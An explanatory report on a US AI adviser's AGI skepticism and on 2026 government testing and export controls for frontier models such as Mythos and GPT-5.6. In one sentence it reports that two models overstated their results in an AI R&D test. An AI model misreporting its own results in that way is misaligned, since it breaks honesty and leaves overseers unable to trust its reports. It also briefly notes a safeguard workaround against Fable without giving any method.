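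Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan was angry at having been misled, and Marcus agreed with him. Marcus had called the scenario a work of fiction when it came out, and now wrote that AGI would not come during Trump's second term. He also thought such stories helped OpenAI and Anthropic raise money. By the end of 2025, even Mowshowitz expected AGI somewhat later than he had before, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*.

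The postponement is good evidence against planning for AGI in 2027, but weaker evidence against planning for AGI at all, since a forecaster who moves the most likely date past 2030 may still see a substantial chance of an earlier one. Marcus exaggerated when he claimed that the country had built its entire AI policy around the idea. Most of the administration had never believed it, according to Ball, and the Action Plan did not use the term.

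In December 2025 Krishnan said that AGI was "not a very useful concept". CNAS had made a reasonable case for that view in July, but the view is hard to reconcile with his August post, because a concept too vague to guide policy is also too vague for one model release to disprove. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Goldman that Altman had dropped the term to avoid regulation. Whatever Altman's motive, a government that stops using the word still has to decide what to do about systems that might automate most research or escape human control.

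### What AI could do by late 2026

AI progress did not stall after GPT-5. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about what optimization tasks computers can solve even approximately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, compared with an earlier record of four in a whole year.

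Models had also become much better at long tasks. They often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and people were combining many such tasks into large projects. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) described how GitHub used AI to rebuild the software behind its coding agent in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and he estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

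Other results from 2026 favor Krishnan. In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models also overstated their results. The low scores bear directly on the runaway self-improvement that Ball's colleagues doubted, because an AI that cannot find better training methods cannot do much to speed up its own development.

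Reliability was also still a problem. In November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The best five averaged 86 percent when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right on every attempt and in every slightly different version.

The most distant forecasts came from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). The institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding forecasting record, said 2047. The institute polled them in April and May, before the wave of mathematical proofs, and such panels have been too cautious before. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of an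 Olympiad gold by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6 percent.

### Which AGI, and by when?

Some people think AGI has already arrived. The blog post *AGI is Here* argued in February 2026 that the newest models met the standards its author would have set in 2018. In August, OpenAI's chief futurist said in *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), an interview published by Krishnan's former firm, that society may have entered an AGI era without fully recognizing it. By stricter definitions, AGI is still some way off.

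| What AGI would have to do | Had AI done it by early December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Reason in new ways, plan and achieve goals (*AGI is Here*) | Arguably yes |
| Outperform people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter, quoted by Goldman) | Probably not; the clearest gains are in mathematics and software |
| Reliably do any cognitive task that a competent person can (the definition of early AGI researchers, also in Goldman) | No, because models still fail some questions that people find easy |
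| Beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation (the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone) | No |

Krishnan gave no definition or deadline, so whether he was right depends on what he meant. If he meant that within a year AI still would not reliably do everything a competent person can, he was right, but this had not been proven when he posted in August 2025. If he meant that AGI would not arrive before Trump leaves office in January 2029, that had not been proven either, and nobody knows yet. The results of late 2026 make early arrival look more plausible than it did when he wrote.

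Krishnan's language had changed by July 2026, when he said on the podcast *Law, disrupted* that "we are riding this exponent" and that models would keep getting better faster. He expected the next 18 months to two years to be critical, and thought countries were only starting to recognize the consequences. He gave practical examples, such as building data centers and bringing production back to the United States.

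He could believe this and still stand by his earlier post, since models can improve very quickly for two years without becoming AGI, and he did not mention AGI in the interview. But he had based his 2025 claim on a model that improved less than people hoped, and by 2026 he was relying on the long-term trend, as his critics had in 2025. Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, had responded to the GPT-5 debate by saying that the model fitted the trend, and that the world would change radically if the trend continued. Krishnan seems to have changed his mind about the speed of progress, although he never said so.

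Whether language models count as AGI may matter less to policy than either side assumed. Thane Ruthenis, commenting under Mowshowitz's reply, was more confident than ever that they would not become AGI. He still put the chance that they would transform the world or wipe out humanity at about 20 percent, and thought policy should be largely the same whether or not they counted as AGI. The government faced a smaller version of this problem in the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials, who had to respond without first deciding how close it was to AGI.

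## Did the return of government model testing in 2026 reverse the policy he defended?

The return of testing only partly reversed the policy. The government's 2026 testing agreements with AI companies were voluntary, and the AI Action Plan had called for such testing the summer before. But in June 2026, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models and persuaded OpenAI to delay a release. Biden's order had given the government no power to do either. Krishnan defended the whole record as consistent.

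### Mythos and the May agreements

Anthropic's Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. The Information reported that in April 2026 the company shared it with selected partners instead of releasing it to the public. About 50 companies had access by early May. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to raise the number to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

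On May 5 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards, or none, so that testers can measure dangerous abilities properly. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased models. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Action Plan.

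The center had never stopped testing, although Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the agreements a sharp change. The administration's tone had changed since Vance's speech in Paris.

*Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, published by The Next Web, reports that Krishnan "helped broker" the May agreements but does not describe his role. NIST's announcement credits only Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the center's director, Chris Fall. The Next Web also mentions a 30-day review window, which is not in the announcement and may come from the executive order that followed.

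### The order of June 2

The day after the agreements, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on Fox Business that the White House might require more. *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) reported that he wanted companies to release future models only after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it.

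Officials disagreed for weeks about how strict and how mandatory the testing should be. The White House postponed one draft order in late May, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found the version Trump signed on June 2 nearly identical. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

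1. The government develops a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask about a model while they are still building it.
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
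4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can fix their systems early.

Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order may be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause prevents officials from using the order itself as a basis for licensing, but it doesn't prevent them from using another law, as they did ten days later.

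The order put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubted that CISA could do the job, because the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

A week later, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd asked for publication to resume in a June 26 letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), noting that the center's reports on DeepSeek had helped developers avoid unsafe Chinese models. Stopping those reports was a strange decision by Krishnan's own measure of success,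 which is market share.

### What happened to Anthropic and OpenAI

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a consumer version of Mythos 5 with safeguards against misuse. The company now needed a license to give any foreign national access, including its own foreign employees. It could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

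Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had reportedly shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, by then outside the White House, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

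The letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that covers emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation covering exports that foreign military intelligence might use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology, and that for years it had advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. The military intelligence rule also names particular countries, whereas Lutnick's letter applied worldwide.

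In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the government's claim to authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. He noted that the House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought the government lacked that power. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

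On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, Krishnan's last day in government. DW reported that Anthropic had promised in return, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

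The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI, rather than legally ordering it, to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Krishnan was in his last week at the science office, but the article does not say whether he took part.

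OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on June 26. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. After CAISI did more testing, the company set the public release for July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the government. A White House official objected: "No such permission is required or granted."

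### "Two things can be true"

Krishnan gave his defense in two interviews after leaving. "There will not be an FDA for AI," he told the Financial Times on July 3, as quoted in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’*. He said that a central agency whose approval process forced developers to hire lawyers would be "sand in the gears", and that Trump would never create one. He did not mention that Hassett had approvingly made the same comparison two months earlier.

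On *Law, disrupted* he repeated that "two things can be true at the exact same time". The administration could oppose red tape and still want to protect the country's critical systems. He recalled Vance asking who would protect a water treatment plant in Indiana, which cannot afford the security that Microsoft or Apple can. Testing, in his account, concerns a very small number of models and only a couple of dangerous abilities, chiefly hacking. The government just wants to see those models "maybe a few days" before people who wish the country harm. (The June order allows up to 30.)

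The principle is sound and fits the Action Plan. A short head start lets defenders repair their systems before attackers get the same tool, and most AI products would never be subject to the process. But Krishnan was defending more than the principle, and the comparison with Biden's order is awkward for him.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Arrangements in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models above a computing threshold, and owners of very large computing clusters | Nobody; developers can volunteer |
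| What is tested | Developers report their own tests for dangers such as help with weapons, hacking and escape from human control | Hacking ability under the June order; wider national security risks under the CAISI agreements |
| Can the government delay a release? | No | Not under the June order, but it stopped Anthropic with export controls and OpenAI accepted a delay on request |
| What is published | No duty to publish companies' reports; the testing institute could publish its own evaluations | The benchmark is classified, and CAISI stopped publishing its reviews in June |

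Krishnan is right that the June order covers fewer dangers than Biden's did. But his point that it covers few models does not distinguish the two policies, because Biden's threshold also exempted all but the largest developers. Biden's threshold was at least public, so a company could work out whether the rule applied to it, whereas the June order's threshold depends on a classified test.

Critics were calling the policy a reversal even before the June interventions. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman in May that it was "a 180" for an administration that had opposed any sort of regulation. Platformer argued that Trump was reviving an idea his own officials had mocked. The charge was somewhat exaggerated then, since voluntary testing had continued throughout. It became much stronger in June, when the government intervened in ways Biden's order never allowed, although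 the written rules were still weaker than Biden's.

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic also conflicts with Krishnan's complaint that Biden had kept American technology from allies. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had put no national cap on chips for Britain, Canada or Japan. The letter made no exception for these countries, and Axios reported that losing access to the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

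### Was the question of blocking a release "moot"?

Quinn asked Krishnan whether the government could review a new model and block its release. Krishnan called the question "theoretical and moot", because in practice the companies and the government had the same goals and worked together well. He said this on July 28, less than seven weeks after Lutnick's letter took two models off the market.

More charitably, Krishnan may have meant that the government would rarely need to use force. Both companies' models were on sale again by then, and according to Axios, OpenAI had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before the Anthropic dispute. Still, Anthropic made its commitments while its best models were under export controls, and OpenAI accepted its delay two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. The risk of receiving such a letter gives companies a strong reason to be collaborative.

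Krishnan's other assurance, that the government was not "picking winners and losers", is hard to reconcile with an order against a single company. Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter. Without a published standard, nobody outside the government can tell whether the security concern was a pretext.

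Anthropic itself wants a law that lets the government block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process. Rozenshtein also thought Congress should write one. Krishnan feared that formal rules would involve lawyers, but the informal approach did too. One of Anthropic's customers sued within weeks, and the law firm Mayer Brown ended its analysis by offering to help clients deal with the uncertainty.

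### Hollywood's example

Krishnan preferred to let the industry organize its own checks. He praised a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a self-regulatory organization in which the most important AI developers would set standards for the industry. Quinn had described it as a global watchdog that would review models for 30 days before release. Krishnan told Quinn he had misread the proposal, and compared it with the Motion Picture Association of America, through which the Hollywood studios rated their own films to keep government censors out. As Krishnan described it, the organization would deal with the few models that have advanced hacking or biological capabilities. Quinn said that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed the idea.

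Krishnan's reason was that the companies have the talent and computing power to do the work. He wanted developers from Britain and the rest of Europe to join, but was as suspicious as ever of international regulators.

He is probably right about the talent. The film comparison is less convincing, because misjudging a hacking model could expose a power grid, while a mistaken film rating lets a child see an unsuitable film. The people who depend on the grid would also have no seat on the board. Gary McGraw, who runs an AI security nonprofit, had told Goldman in May that he feared "the foxes might be asked to guard the chicken house", a similar objection to the government's reliance on companies' cooperation.

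### Who caused the backlash?

By 2026 the administration's AI policy also faced a backlash from voters, which Krishnan blamed on "doomer" messaging. Sacks had made a more elaborate version of this claim in November 2025, saying that a network of wealthy donors had manufactured the public's distrust (Fortune, 2025).

Figures from the research group Data Center Watch, which PYMNTS took from the Financial Times, give this theory little support. A majority of Americans favored tough AI regulation, and local opposition halted at least 75 data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Warnings about extinction may have influenced some of those people, and a poll about regulation cannot show why they hold their opinions. But people who oppose a building project near them usually do so for local reasons. Some people in Washington told the Financial Times that deregulation had contributed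 to the backlash.

### Too little power

Other critics worried more about the testers' weakness than about a reversal. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that CAISI had only a minor role in the decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. The center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but the results had little influence on a struggle among cabinet members, White House staff, business leaders and Sacks. No law requires anyone in the government or the companies to listen to the center.

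CAISI's funding for the year was about $15 million, including a loan. Britain's AI Security Institute had almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff. The published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none that CAISI found. A House bill would raise the center's budget to $20 million and write its role into law, which would at least make it harder for a future White House to sideline the center.

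### After Krishnan left

The framework that the June order called for was ready by the August 1 deadline, but officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In early September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the text (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News (2026).

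Large companies had read the framework by then, but open-source developers had mostly been left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Krishnan had left before any of this, but he had warned for years about something similar, a rule that only big companies could cope with. The government then gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government later declined to produce the key documents.

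Trump meanwhile turned to self-regulation. At the end of September he brought technology executives together to sign a voluntary pact, and his order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Leong (2026) in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. By early November the term was also in the testing body's latest name, which had changed from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

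The renamed center still had no permanent director and had not resumed publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of November 8. The White House had removed one director in April after four days, and his replacement, Fall, had resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that political pressure would then alter or mute the center's findings to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to Trump might bring it more attention and money.
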